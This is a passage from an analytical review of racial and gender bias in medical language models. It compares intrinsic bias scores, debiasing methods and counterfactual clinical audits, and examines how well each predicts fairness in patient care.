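They also tried hiding ethnicity. The number of tasks with a significant recall gap between Black patients and another group rose from five to seven. The gap favoured Black patients in one of the original five tasks and in five of the seven afterwards. When they hid the patient's language, the number of recall gaps stayed at seven.

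The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is good evidence that this debiasing method did little for clinical fairness. It can't show whether lowering the intrinsic score would make clinical predictions fairer, because they did not report the debiased model's log-probability score, which may not have fallen.

### Lower scores without a fairness test

Xie and colleagues did measure intrinsic bias before and after debiasing, using their medical versions of SEAT and StereoSet. They tried three methods. SentenceDebias finds the direction in embedding space along which sentences about different groups differ most. If v is that direction, as a vector of length 1, the method subtracts each embedding's component along it:

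$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP) also removes directions, but finds them by training a classifier to separate stereotyped sentences from anti-stereotyped ones. The dropout method trains a model further on Wikipedia text while switching off a random 10 per cent of its units at each step.

SentenceDebias improved the intrinsic score most often. Xie and colleagues count an improvement in 51 of 60 comparisons, which cover 15 models, two kinds of bias and two tests. Going by the signs in their results table, the count is 50, and one of those can't be right. The table shows ALBERT-base, a smaller relative of BERT, moving 0.073 closer to zero on the LGBTQ+ version of SEAT, but its score started at −0.012. By the same signs, INLP improved the score in 44 of 60 comparisons and dropout in 23 of 48.

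Most of the bias remained after SentenceDebias was applied. The method lowered the average race score on the StereoSet-style test by 6.6 points, from about 74 per cent to 68 per cent, but the ideal score is 50 per cent.

Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned four medically adapted models on biomedical tasks. In PubMedQA, models answer yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts. In HoC, they label text about cancer by topic, and in BC5CDR, they find the names of drugs and diseases. After debiasing, scores fell by an average of about 1.2 points on PubMedQA, 0.7 on HoC and 0.4 on BC5CDR across the four models and three debiasing methods. The paper's averages are a quarter smaller, apparently because Xie and colleagues divided the sum of three changes by four. BioBART had the largest single loss on PubMedQA, falling from 78.6 to 75.1 per cent after debiasing with dropout.

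The PubMedQA test has 500 questions, so 1.2 points is six questions, a difference that could be chance for any one model. But 11 of the 12 models scored lower after debiasing and the other stayed the same, so debiasing probably does lower scores slightly.

None of these tasks compares patient groups, and a model's average accuracy can stay the same while its predictions become more or less fair. Suppose a model is right for 80 per cent of white patients and 70 per cent of Black patients, with equal numbers of each. Its accuracy is 75 per cent, and it would still be 75 per cent if debiasing changed the two figures to 76 and 74, or to 85 and 65. *Beyond Accuracy*, a paper on medical models such as MedGemma, hypothesises that accuracy and stability under demographic changes are separate capabilities.

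Xie and colleagues also updated all the models' weights during fine-tuning, which could have restored some of the associations they had weakened. They report no intrinsic scores measured after fine-tuning.

### When intrinsic tests disagree

A developer also has to choose which intrinsic score to lower, and SEAT and the StereoSet-style test can give opposite results. BioGPT, for example, had an anti-stereotyped race score of −0.684 on SEAT but preferred the stereotyped sentence 78 per cent of the time on the StereoSet-style test.

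Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between the two tests, calculated from Xie and colleagues' published figures, is −0.26 for race and 0.08 for LGBTQ+ bias, so BioGPT is not an isolated case. Ranking the models by the absolute value of their SEAT scores raises the correlations to 0.66 and 0.46. The two tests therefore give fairly similar results for which models have strong associations, but different results for which group those associations stereotype. Part of the similarity comes from the medically adapted models, which have high race scores on both tests. A developer needs to know the direction of a bias, because a correction in the wrong direction would make it worse.

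SEAT and StereoSet also gave conflicting results on whether debiasing had worked. In 10 of the 30 pairs of results for SentenceDebias, one score improved and the other got worse. For race, this happened in all three Llama 2-type models, including the medically adapted BiomedGPT. BiomedGPT's SEAT score moved from −0.805 to about −0.72, a small improvement, while its preference for stereotyped sentences on StereoSet rose from 81 to about 96 per cent. A developer using only one of the tests would have kept the change with SEAT but rejected it with StereoSet, and would have needed a clinical test to know which decision was right.

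### Fairer predictions from unchanged embeddings

Researchers at Utrecht University approached the problem from the other end. Sogancioglu and Kaya (2022), in *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on depression prediction*, left the embeddings alone and changed the clinical notes used to train a classifier. They first scored four sets of embeddings with a measure called Direct Bias,

$$\text{Direct Bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{w}|\cos(w,g)|$$

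where g is a gender direction calculated from pairs such as "he" and "she", and the N words w are terms for depression and its symptoms. They then trained classifiers to detect depression from 360 hospital notes, balanced by gender and diagnosis, and tested them on 312 others. Each test note appeared once with male pronouns and once with female ones. Depending on the embeddings, changing the pronouns changed between 10 and 30 of the 312 predictions.

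To isolate the effect of the embeddings, Sogancioglu and Kaya took the gender words out of the training notes. The classifiers then had little chance to learn a link between gender and depression from the notes, so a difference between the two versions of a test note probably came from the embeddings. The table gives the ratio between the two genders' rates of missed depression, where 1 means equal rates, for two standard kinds of classifier:

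| Embeddings | Direct Bias | Ratio, support vector machine | Ratio, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.02, towards women | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.04, towards men | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| word2vec (news text) | 0.04, towards women | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| BioWordVec (biomedical text) | 0.09, towards men | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The direction of the bias in the embeddings matched its direction in the predictions. Every support vector machine missed fewer cases in the gender that its embeddings placed closer to depression. The size of the bias did not match for these classifiers, since the embeddings with the highest intrinsic score gave the second-fairest result. Sogancioglu and Kaya conclude that the score and its effect are not strongly correlated. With random forests, however, ranking the embeddings by intrinsic score gives the same order as ranking them by bias in the predictions. With four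 sets of embeddings, two of them tied, that would happen by chance about one time in twelve.

They also added a gender-swapped copy of every training note. With the support vector machine, the ratio rose to 0.97 for all four sets of embeddings. The embeddings had not changed, so their Direct Bias scores stayed the same. A classifier can therefore become much fairer by this ratio without any improvement in the intrinsic score.

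Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah (2023), in *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on patient phenotyping*, extended the experiment to alcohol abuse, substance abuse and other psychiatric disorders. Swapping the pronouns changed an average of 4.6 per cent of predictions across the 16 combinations of condition and embeddings. The worst result was for the alcohol abuse classifier built on BERT, whose predictions changed for 30 of 210 notes. Removing gender words from the training notes left the average almost unchanged, at 4.5 per cent, but raised the rate for the depression classifier built on word2vec from 4 per cent to 25. Adding swapped copies reduced the average to 0.4 per cent, and average accuracy rose slightly.

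The swapped copies succeed partly because the researchers swapped the same list of words in training and in the test. A classifier trained on both versions of every note learns to ignore those words. Its predictions could still depend on other signs of gender, such as a mention of the patient's husband.

In a later study from the same group, *Fairness in AI-Based Mental Health* (2024), Sogancioglu, Mosteiro and colleagues built one classifier to detect depression and another to predict violent incidents among psychiatric inpatients in a Dutch hospital. The original violence model's recall for women was 68 per cent of its recall for men. Adding swapped copies cut the share of predictions that changed with the pronouns from 8 to 3 per cent, but recall for women stayed at 66 per cent of men's. Giving more weight to under-represented combinations of gender and outcome instead raised women's relative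 recall to 76 per cent, but lowered the share of changed predictions only to 6 per cent.

With the depression classifier, the share of changed predictions similarly fell from 4 per cent to zero while the recall ratio stayed at 0.79. But there may have been no real recall gap to close. The researchers always divided the lower recall by the higher one, and each test sample had only about a dozen depressed patients of each gender, so chance alone would bring the average ratio well below 1.

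### Removing race from inside a model

*Hurtful Words* opens with an example from SciBERT, the scientific model that Zhang and colleagues started from. Given a note about a patient who "became belligerent and violent", SciBERT completed "sent to" with "hospital" if the patient was white and "prison" if the patient was Black. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found a related association in two versions of Gemma 2, a general chat model from Google, and tried to remove it.

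Ahsan and Wallace used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the features correspond to a recognisable concept. To find the feature for race, they ran discharge notes from Black and white patients through the model and looked for the feature that best predicted the patient's race. It was active on "African American" and on conditions more common in Black patients, but also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

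Ahsan and Wallace first turned the feature up while the model read 500 hospital summaries and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Doing the same with features for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points. None of the models' explanations mentioned race. The effect was large partly because they had used a separate set of notes to pick a strength that produced many "yes" answers while keeping the text fluent. The result shows that the feature can drive a judgement when it is unusually strong, but not how much it matters at its normal strength.

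Turning the feature off is the better test of debiasing. In the first experiment, the models invented patients with a given disease, which is close to an intrinsic test:

| Black patients among those invented | Original | With an anti-stereotype instruction | Feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

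Ahsan and Wallace then gave the models clinical tasks. They asked whether the patient in a real hospital summary was at risk of one of the same three conditions, or whether to give medication to a patient in a pain case. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the patient was described as Black or white. The researchers measured bias as the difference between the two versions in the log-odds of answering "yes". It ranged from 0.15 for cocaine abuse to 0.51 for fibroids. If a model answers "yes" for half of the white patients, a difference of 0.51 means it does so for about 62 per cent of otherwise identical Black patients.

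This time they turned off every feature related to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. Bias stayed the same in three of the five comparisons and fell slightly in the other two, by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension. Turning the features off in five layers at once worked no better. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced bias in four of the five comparisons. In the fifth, cocaine abuse, the instruction overcorrected and made the model more likely to answer "yes" for white patients.

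Of the medical studies, this one comes closest to the three-step experiment. The edit nearly halved the model's tendency to generate Black patients with cocaine abuse, but a broader edit had no measurable effect on its racial bias in identifying cocaine abuse in real notes. The result may not hold for larger or medically specialised models, since those tested were small and general, and the notes came from only one hospital.

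Ahsan and Wallace suggest that models may represent race compactly in simple prompts, while in long notes the representation is spread out and mixed with clinical concepts. Earlier work on OLMo by Ahsan and colleagues supports the first part of this. They could change an invented patient's gender by altering a single layer, but changing the patient's race required altering several neighbouring layers at once and was less reliable.

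More elaborate edits may do better. *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, a 2026 study of bias in clinical classification, uses three general models with seven or eight billion parameters. It compares its method with instructions and with two existing ways of steering a model's activations. One adds the same correction to every response, while the other, FairSteer, adds one only when a detector finds signs of bias. Both need pairs of clinical texts that differ only in the patient's group. A developer who has such pairs can also run a counterfactual swap, so an intrinsic test loses much of its convenience.

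### Why behaviour can stay the same when the score falls

Debiasing often removes what the test measures and little else. SentenceDebias subtracts an embedding's component along v, which makes the embedding's similarity to v zero, so a test that uses the same direction will detect no bias. But gender may also be encoded in other directions, for example through words about pregnancy, a husband or a typically female job. A classifier can combine these clues to predict the patient's gender. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the classifier was still right 87 per cent of the time.

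A model that cannot detect gender may still have a recall gap between women and men. In the 2024 violence study, Sogancioglu and colleagues replaced or removed the listed gender words in both the training and test notes. Swapping pronouns could then have no effect, because none were left. Recall for women was still 71 per cent of recall for men. The notes may have described women's warning signs differently, or the classifier may have had too few examples of women with violent incidents to learn from. The data included 166 such women, compared with 259 men.

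The score can also improve because the model has got worse. Xie and colleagues cite a finding by Meade and colleagues that debiasing can push a model towards random guessing, which looks fair on a StereoSet-style test. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the four medical models lost little accuracy, which suggests that this didn't happen to them.

### How debiasing can remove medical information

Some links between groups and diseases are true, and a model may store them together with the false ones. Ahsan and colleagues showed that gender and disease can overlap closely in OLMo. When they repeated their copying experiment with the activations for "prostate" instead of "Male", every invented patient was again male. Copying the same activations also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about jobs such as nursing. An edit that removed maleness from the model could therefore weaken both a stereotype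 about nurses and the model's knowledge of who can get prostate cancer.

Xie and colleagues suspect that something similar explains their results. They think debiasing hurt performance on PubMedQA most because answering medical questions depends more on information about race and sexual orientation than the other tasks do, so useful knowledge disappeared along with the bias. For HoC, they suggest that the model's representations of stereotyped diseases overlap with those of cancers. They did not test either explanation.

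Average results can hide this kind of damage. Zhang and colleagues measured performance on the 57 tasks by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a classifier separates patients with a condition from those without it. A perfect classifier scores 100 per cent. They report that scores before and after debiasing correlated at 0.996. But for conduction disorders, faults in the heart's electrical signalling, the score fell from 39 to 27 per cent when the model was given all the notes. Some other tasks improved, so the drop may be chance, but it would matter to a hospital that planned to use the model for heart patients.

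Adversarial debiasing can do harm even when it works perfectly. If a model has no information about gender or anything correlated with it, it has to flag men and women at the same rate. In Zhang and colleagues' data, about 38 per cent of men and 26 per cent of women had coronary atherosclerosis, or narrowed heart arteries. (The paper's column headings swap these figures, since only this order fits the overall rate of 32.7 per cent.) If a model flagged 32 of every 100 men and 32 of every 100 women, it would at best miss six men who have the disease and wrongly flag six women who don't. Zhang and colleagues therefore doubt that this kind of debiasing is desirable in medicine, and suggest debiasing during fine-tuning, when developers could aim for equal recall instead.

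Most intrinsic scores don't help developers avoid these losses. Direct Bias is calculated from the size of each association, whether or not the association is true, so the link between women and breast cancer raises the score just as an unfounded link would. To keep what Sogancioglu and colleagues call accurate biases and remove the others, a developer would first have to sort them disease by disease. Xie and colleagues leave that judgement to medical professionals.

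## What an unbiased answer is when disease rates differ between groups

Most intrinsic tests treat zero as the ideal score, where zero means that the model links a disease or trait equally strongly with every group. This is not always the right target in medicine. A model that gave men and women the same probability of ovarian cancer would score zero for that disease but be wrong. Some links between groups and diseases are true, others are stereotypes, and many are true but exaggerated. A tester has to decide what the model's associations should match before calling a score biased.

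Few benchmarks make this decision explicit. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) classified 32 of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models as rewarding a model for ignoring group differences. More than half measured associations without specifying whether a model should describe the world as it is or as it should be. A medical prompt such as "A woman is diagnosed with ____" doesn't specify this either.

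### Three reference points

A tester can compare a model with equal rates for all groups, with real disease rates, or with how often the training text mentions a disease near each group. If the model gives two groups the probabilities p̂₁ and p̂₂ of having a disease, one formula covers all three:

$$\text{bias} = \left|\log\frac{\hat p_1}{\hat p_2} - r\right|$$

Here r is zero for equal rates. Otherwise, r is the logarithm of the ratio of the groups' real rates or of their numbers of mentions.

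Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, give both sets of figures for diabetes. In American survey data, 1,310 of every 10,000 Black people and 860 of every 10,000 white people have it, a ratio of 1.52. In The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text for training language models, terms for diabetes occur near terms for Black people 73,293 times and near terms for white people 129,358 times, a ratio of 0.57. The formula gives these scores for three imaginary models:

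| The model's associations match | Bias, judged by equal rates | Bias, judged by real rates | Bias, judged by The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 0 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Real rates | 0.42 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Mentions in The Pile | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0 |

Equal rates across groups are the right standard for words about character, such as "noncompliant", and for cases that clinicians have written so that the patient's group should not matter. Applying this standard everywhere can make a model less accurate. Wang and colleagues tested four debiasing prompts on three large models, using nonmedical questions whose correct answers differ between groups. The prompts nearly always lowered the models' scores. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that such failures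 come from a fairness shortcut rather than a lack of ability. If so, a medical score near zero could also come from a shortcut.

A comparison with equal rates, like a counterfactual swap, misses errors that affect everyone. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compared language models' simulated answers to a depression questionnaire with American survey data. The simulated scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group that had a benchmark, and a comparison between groups would miss the part of the error the groups share.

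"Real prevalence" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either the rate within a group or the group's share of all patients. At the diabetes rates above, a country with five white residents for every Black one, roughly the American ratio, would have more than three white patients for every Black patient. A patient would be more likely to be white even though diabetes is more common among Black people. Studies that have a model invent patients test it against the share, while Cross-Care compares models with the rate.

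### Comparing models with real disease rates

Chen and colleagues compiled terms for 89 diseases, six racial or ethnic groups and three genders. They counted how often disease and group terms appeared near each other in The Pile, mainly within a window of 250 tokens (words or parts of words). They then had models score ten sentence templates, such as "[disease] is more common in [group] patients", and ranked the groups for each disease by average score. They looked for real rates for all 89 diseases, but the sources were too inconsistent, so they used 15 diseases for which an American government survey had comparable figures for five racial groups and two genders.

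They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, a form of rank correlation. It takes every possible pair of groups and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. With C pairs in the same order, D pairs in opposite orders and n groups,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. For diabetes, the real order from highest to lowest is Indigenous, Hispanic, Black, Asian, white. Llama 3 70B's order was Asian, white, Black, Indigenous, Hispanic. The two orders agree on two of the ten pairs (Indigenous above Hispanic, and Asian above white) and disagree on the other eight, so tau is (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6.

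Models' average tau for race and gender ranged from −0.73 to 0.33 across the four languages tested, with a median of −0.05. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of models' knowledge of real population statistics, also found that models lack knowledge of these statistics for disease risk.

Alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, did not correct the rankings, and its effects on Llama 2 70B were inconsistent. In the chat version, tau for gender rose from −0.60 to 0.33 in English but fell from 0.07 to −0.60 in Chinese. Tau for race in English stayed at −0.17, and further training on medical text only changed the race figure to −0.14.

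Chen and colleagues also tested the Pythia and Mamba models, which were trained only on The Pile. The models' rankings agreed more with The Pile's than with those based on real disease rates, especially for gender, but the models often ranked a different racial group first than The Pile did. Matching The Pile's racial rankings would not have made the models much more accurate, because the average tau between those rankings and the real ones is about −0.05, calculated from the paper's figures for the 15 diseases. The Pile mentions white people most often for 87 of the 89 diseases, partly because they are the largest group. The counts may also include phrases like "white blood cells", which the researchers could not filter out.

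The low scores may reflect the method as much as the models' medical knowledge. Cross-Care, like CLIMB's AssocMAD, does not correct for how probable a group word is in general. In 41 of the 72 combinations of model and language in the paper's tables, one racial group ranked first for all 89 diseases. All four Llama 3 models ranked Asian patients first for every disease in English and Black patients first for every disease in French, which looks more like an effect of the wording than of what the models learned about disease.

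Gender scores have the same problem. A model that always ranks men above women gets a tau of 0.20 on these 15 diseases, and one that always ranks women first gets −0.20. Of the 72 gender scores, 55 are exactly 0.20 or −0.20, although a few of the models with those scores did not rank the same gender first for every disease.

It is also possible to get a high tau without medical knowledge. Using the ranking "Indigenous, white, Black, Hispanic, Asian" for every disease would give an average tau of about 0.6, far above every model. The real rates are imperfect too, since the table gives Indigenous people a chronic kidney disease rate of zero, probably because the figure is missing.

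Chen and colleagues did not test the models on any clinical task and left the effect on clinical decisions to future work. Their results are therefore evidence that the models' associations do not follow disease rates, but not evidence that the models diagnose patients badly.

### Associations that contradict the training notes

If a model copied its associations from its training text, developers could correct them by correcting the text. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) tested whether ClinicalBERT's associations matched those in the MIMIC-III hospital notes it was trained on. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, described the patient in each as one of eight combinations of race and sex, and blanked out a word about behaviour, such as "agitated", "refused" or "requested". When ClinicalBERT gave that word a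 significantly different probability than it did for a white man, Soetan checked whether the notes about the two racial groups differed in the same direction.

In 21 of 32 significant findings, the differences in word probabilities between patient groups did not match the differences in how often the words appeared in clinical notes. For Black patients, 12 of 15 did not match. For example, "refused" appears 15.4 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 7.8 times in notes about white patients, but ClinicalBERT gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man. Soetan concludes that the bias comes mostly from the model instead of the data, so rebalancing the data is unlikely to be enough.

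The evidence for this is weak. If each finding were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 would occur about 11 per cent of the time. The paper's tables list only 17 results as significant. Of the 16 that can be compared with the notes, 13 contradict them. That is a more uneven split, but the published rates imply very small counts, such as one use of "agitated" in the notes about Hispanic patients and none in those about Asian patients. Seven of the 13 contradictions would reverse if a word had appeared one more or one fewer time in one group's notes.

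The correction for multiple testing is also doubtful. Two of the findings have a p-value of 0.050, which can pass that correction only if every test it covers is significant. The correction must therefore have left out the nonsignificant tests.

When a model's association contradicts the hospital notes, the model may still have learned it from text. Soetan sorted the notes by the race in each patient's hospital record, but ClinicalBERT processes only the text, where phrases like "black female patient" may be rare. ClinicalBERT was also trained on general text before it was trained on hospital notes, so some associations could come from that earlier training. The audit gives developers a reason not to assume that balancing word counts in hospital notes will balance a model's associations. But it doesn't show that the data are unimportant, and in Zhang and colleagues' clinical BERT, the link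 between men and high blood pressure did match the notes.

### Sex differences, from anatomy to heart disease

A difference between the sexes is most clearly correct for diagnoses that depend on reproductive anatomy. A model should link ovarian cancer with women and prostate cancer with men almost exclusively, and a score near zero would suggest that it hasn't learned these links. The 13 models tested in CLIMB largely failed to make this distinction. Even for these diagnoses, recorded sex is only a guide to anatomy, because a transgender man may still need cervical screening.

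With heart disease, true links shade into stereotypes. Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, had GPT-4 and GPT-4o each write 15,000 cases covering 15 conditions. These are some of the results:

| Condition | Model | Men among invented patients | Men among real patients |
|---|---|---|---|
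| Heart attack | GPT-4o | 93% | about 61% |
| Heart failure | GPT-4 | 90% | about 50% |
| High blood pressure | GPT-4 | 88% | about 49% |

The link between men and heart attacks is true but exaggerated, whereas the other two have almost no basis in the real figures. Part of the exaggeration may come from asking for a single patient. If 61 per cent of heart attack patients are men, a man is the best guess every time, and a model that always chose one would not necessarily treat heart attacks as a male disease. The same explanation doesn't apply to high blood pressure, which affects the sexes about equally.

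Newer reasoning models exaggerate in the same way. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 36,000 invented cases of 18 conditions from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Both models consistently overrepresented whichever sex has more real patients. They also overstated the share of Black patients, by a median of 44 percentage points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1. In a small sample of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 described diseases as "more prevalent in" certain groups but gave no figures, so it may have learned the direction of a difference but not its size.

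A model can also leave out a true link and add a false one in the same task. *GPT-4 improves sex-specificity in cardiovascular patient education but may perpetuate gender biases* describes heart-health leaflets that GPT-4 rewrote for men. Four of the seven omitted erectile dysfunction, a real warning sign of heart disease, although the prompt asked for it. The model also used generalisations such as men "bottling up emotions". Counting statements about men would not distinguish these leaflets from good ones.

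A developer who weakens all of a model's associations between groups and diseases risks losing the true ones. *FairLLaVA* (2026), a debiasing method for models that write chest X-ray reports, largely preserved group patterns, but this was checked only for findings present in at least 70 per cent of a group.

### Race as a stand-in for something else

Race is a more contested case because it often stands in for ancestry, social conditions, or both. The sickle cell gene is common in people whose ancestors lived where malaria was widespread, which includes much of Africa but also parts of India, the Middle East and the Mediterranean. A model that links the disease with Black patients matches American rates, but it could miss the disease in a patient of Indian descent. A blood test shows whether a patient has the disease, and a model given the result no longer needs the patient's race.

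Social conditions can also produce real differences between groups. Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)*, cite a finding that Black women in the United States were about three times as likely as white women to die from pregnancy-related causes in 2024. They attribute the gap to structural inequality, since it existed even among women in similar health. One model could use this association to recommend closer follow-up. Another could do harm by treating complications in Black women as normal, or by looking for a biological cause and ignoring poor care. A test that checks only whether the association matches real rates would give both models the same score.

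Medical literature can also be an unreliable standard. For years, a common American formula estimated higher kidney function for Black patients than for white patients with the same blood result, which could make Black patients' disease look milder and delay their treatment. In 2021, an American task force recommended a formula that doesn't use race. *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* cites a study in which Bard, ChatGPT, Claude and GPT-4 gave race-based answers about kidney function, lung capacity and skin thickness. A model could learn such answers from respected medical sources.

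Medical models that ignore race can also be worse at correcting racial disparities than models that take it into account, according to Zink and colleagues (2024), cited by Wang and colleagues. Whether including race helps depends on the model's other inputs and how it uses the information.

*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B by giving it only a patient's race, ethnicity or gender and asking about the risk of type 2 diabetes. The model sometimes correctly stated that diabetes is more common among Black and Hispanic Americans, and sometimes stated that it is more common among white Americans. Its answers about men and women were also contradictory.

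When Chaturvedi and colleagues added patients' demographics to full clinical notes, their language models predicted diabetes better overall, but in one hospital's data the differences between racial groups and between men and women grew. The improvement is puzzling because the researchers had matched patients with and without diabetes by age, gender and race, so a true difference in disease rates should have helped little. They warn that the gains may come from unstable shortcuts instead of evidence about the individual patient.

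### How one score can go with better or worse diagnosis

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 men and 1,000 women come to a clinic with the same symptoms, and 300 of them have a certain disease. One model links the disease with men, so it sends all the men and none of the women for a scan. Another model has no such link and sends 500 men and 500 women for one.

| Patients who have the disease | Found by the model that scans only men | Found by the model that ignores sex |
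|---|---|---|
| 200 men, 100 women | 200 | 150 |
| 150 men, 150 women | 150 | 150 |
| 100 men, 200 women | 100 | 150 |

The first model has the same association score in every row, but it finds more patients than the second when the disease is more common in men and fewer when it is more common in women. It never finds a woman with the disease, so its recall gap is as large as possible in all three rows, even where it finds more patients overall. Real models have more evidence than a patient's sex, which makes these effects smaller.

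Krieger and colleagues' second experiment shows that a true link between gender and disease can make a model's diagnosis worse for an individual patient. They swapped the gender in 50 real notes about heart and circulation patients and had GPT-4o list ten likely diagnoses, 100 times for each version. One patient had an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery that is more common in men. GPT-4o ranked it 9.1 on average for the female version and 6.2 for the male version. The lower ranking for the female version fits the real rates, but it put the correct diagnosis further down the list.

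Diagnosis was significantly worse for the female version in eight of the 50 notes and better in three, two of them cases of blood clots in the lung. Every patient had a cardiovascular disease, so the experiment could detect the harm of a missed diagnosis but not the benefit of sparing a healthy woman an unnecessary scan.

If an intrinsic test adds up a model's associations between groups and diseases whether or not they are true, its score combines associations that help diagnosis with ones that hurt it. Their effects on accuracy can cancel out, so the score may not predict accuracy at all, even if each association affects the model's answers. The distance between the model's associations and the real disease rates should be a better predictor.

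Xing and Gouliev's experiments allow a rough check of whether models that match real racial distributions more closely also treat patients more equally, but not of whether they are more accurate. They instructed five models to follow real American racial distributions when inventing patients with ten diseases, and every model deviated significantly on all ten. The same models then diagnosed real emergency cases in which only the patient's race changed. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 came closest to the real distributions and were the only two with no significant racial differences in diagnosis. But Grok 3, the third closest, had the most differences. The rank correlation between the two results, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.56, which is in the expected direction but far from significant with five models.

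## How well downstream medical tests stand in for patient care

Researchers use downstream results, such as a changed diagnosis or a recall gap, to check intrinsic scores, but these results are themselves substitutes for observing the care that patients receive. If a downstream test predicts care poorly, an intrinsic score's success or failure at predicting that test's results may not matter much.

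Downstream tests vary in how close they come to care. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical benchmarks, sorts them into three levels of autonomy and realism. It recommends judging models level by level, because a model that does well at one level can collapse at the next. For questions about bias, a finer ordering is more useful:

| Test, from furthest to closest to care | What it can show about bias | What it misses |
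|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Whether the model knows facts that matter to particular groups | How it treats patients from those groups |
| Written cases with a counterfactual swap | Whether changing the patient's stated group changes the answer | Bias that comes from other details in the case |
| Tasks on real records | Performance gaps between groups of real patients | Whether the gap comes from the model, the illnesses or the labels |
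| Clinicians using the output | Whether the model's advice widens or narrows gaps in their decisions | Whether anyone's health changes |
| Patient outcomes | Whether some groups fare worse with the tool | Small differences, unless the trial is very large |

Tests lower in the table are more realistic, but they make causes harder to identify. A swap test can show that the word "Black" changed an answer, whereas a trial may show worse outcomes for Black patients without showing why.

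### Exam scores and clinical skill

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, checked whether models with higher exam scores also do better on clinical tasks. They collected 702 evaluations of 85 models from 168 studies. The best predictor was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions based on the American medical licensing exam, with a rank correlation of 0.59. MedQA's average correlation with other medical question sets was 0.81. MedQA scores predicted performance on diagnosis and treatment fairly well, but were much weaker predictors of how well models communicate with patients, manage their care overall and extract information from text.

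Even the correlation of 0.59 may overstate how well exams predict patient care, because the "clinical" evaluations were themselves mostly tests. About 39 per cent used written cases, 23 per cent quizzes and 16 per cent specialist board exams, and two-thirds of all the evaluations were multiple-choice. MedQA scores correlated considerably less with results on written cases and patients' questions than with results on board exams.

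Much of the correlation may also reflect general ability. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, correlated with clinical performance at 0.54, and HumanEval, a programming test, at 0.52. An exam score may therefore help a hospital tell a strong model from a weak one, but not choose between two strong ones.

PubMedQA, which Xie and colleagues used to measure how much debiasing hurt performance, was the second-worst predictor among the 15 benchmarks, at 0.39. Kim and Yoon left out BERT-type models, so this figure may not apply to all the models that Xie and colleagues debiased. But the figure suggests that losing a point on PubMedQA is weak evidence that a model would do worse in a clinic.

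None of this shows whether exam scores predict bias. When a study reported the proportion of biased answers, Kim and Yoon reversed the scale and counted it as another performance score, so their correlations don't separate fairness from accuracy.

### Changed urgency in a triage audit

Swap tests address bias directly. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* used 352 real records from a children's emergency department. Ten open models gave each child one of five urgency levels, then did so again after the researchers had added one of 39 phrases about the child's background or the state of the department. The prompt told the models to ignore details such as race, language and insurance. The researchers dropped one model because it gave the same answer in all five identical runs for only 4 per cent of cases. The others changed the urgency level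 this often:

| Model | After a phrase about race or language | After a phrase about insurance, income, neighbourhood or housing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned for triage | 5% | 5% |
| MedLLaMA2 7B (medical) | 11% | 7% |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 13% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23% | 26% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 40% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 53% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 58% | 59% |
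| MedGemma 27B, text version (medical) | 72% | 71% |

Neither size nor medical training made a model reliably more stable. The rates also depend heavily on the cases. On 245 cases in the style of a triage handbook, phrases about race or language changed the two GPT-OSS models' answers about half as often. The figures for the text version of MedGemma are doubtful, because the paper elsewhere gives it a rate of about 17 per cent across all 39 phrases, which is too low to fit with the table even if the remaining phrases had no effect.

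The results for the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B model show how much it matters that the audit compares each answer with the one for the bare record:

| Phrase added | Judged less urgent | Judged more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Black | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
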